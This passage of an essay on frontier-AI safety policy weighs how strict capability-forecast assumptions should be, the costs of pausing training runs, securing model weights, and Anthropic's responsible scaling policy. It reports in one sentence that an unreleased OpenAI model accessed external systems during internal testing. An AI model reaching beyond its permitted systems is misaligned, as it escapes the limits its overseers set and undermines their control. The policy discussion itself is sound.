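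But a strict assumption produces false alarms. In the worked example, the best forecast for the finished model is 39.6%, or 48.6% with the allowances. Both are below the 50% threshold, and the chance that the true figure exceeds it is about one in three. A developer who acts on the upper forecast of 54.3% would protect the model unnecessarily about two times out of three. This is worthwhile if the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model underprotected is more than about three times the cost of protecting it. When the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, stricter storage of the weights easily meets that test, but cancelling a useful model might not.

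Delay is also expensive. Training can continue during testing, but the developer may have to pause if the run reaches the end of its safe range before the result arrives. At the prices used earlier, a full run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $1 billion to $1.6 billion in rented chips. If it took 100 days, a 14-day pause would leave $150 million to $220 million of rented computing idle. Developers sometimes accept such costs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold in August while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

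More demanding tests can also produce results too late. Anthropic explains that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. The most realistic test of a checkpoint may likewise give a reliable answer only when no thief would still choose that checkpoint. A quick fine-tuning test with a wide margin can be more useful for setting the next retest date.

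An assumption can be so strict that no test result would change what the developer does. For example, if the assumed attacker is a state that can finish the training run itself, nearly every checkpoint of a frontier model might count as dangerous. In a report that Anthropic quotes, the research institute RAND judges that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". If the developer can't provide that level of protection, the useful decision is whether to train the model at all, and a more exact fine-tuning score will do little to inform it.

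Competition is another argument against strictness. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. For this reason, it separated what it promises to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and he describes its basic design principle as flexibility. A flexible policy can adapt to better evidence, but it also lets a company choose weaker assumptions when a strict test would delay a product.

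The dispute is easier to settle when each response has its own standard of evidence. Moving weights to more secure storage costs relatively little and can be reversed, so it is sensible to do this when the upper forecast for a strong adversary passes the threshold. Stopping a run for months costs far more, so a developer could reasonably require that the best forecast pass the threshold for an adversary it has good reason to fear. The developer should set both triggers before the first test, while nobody yet knows which of them would delay the model.
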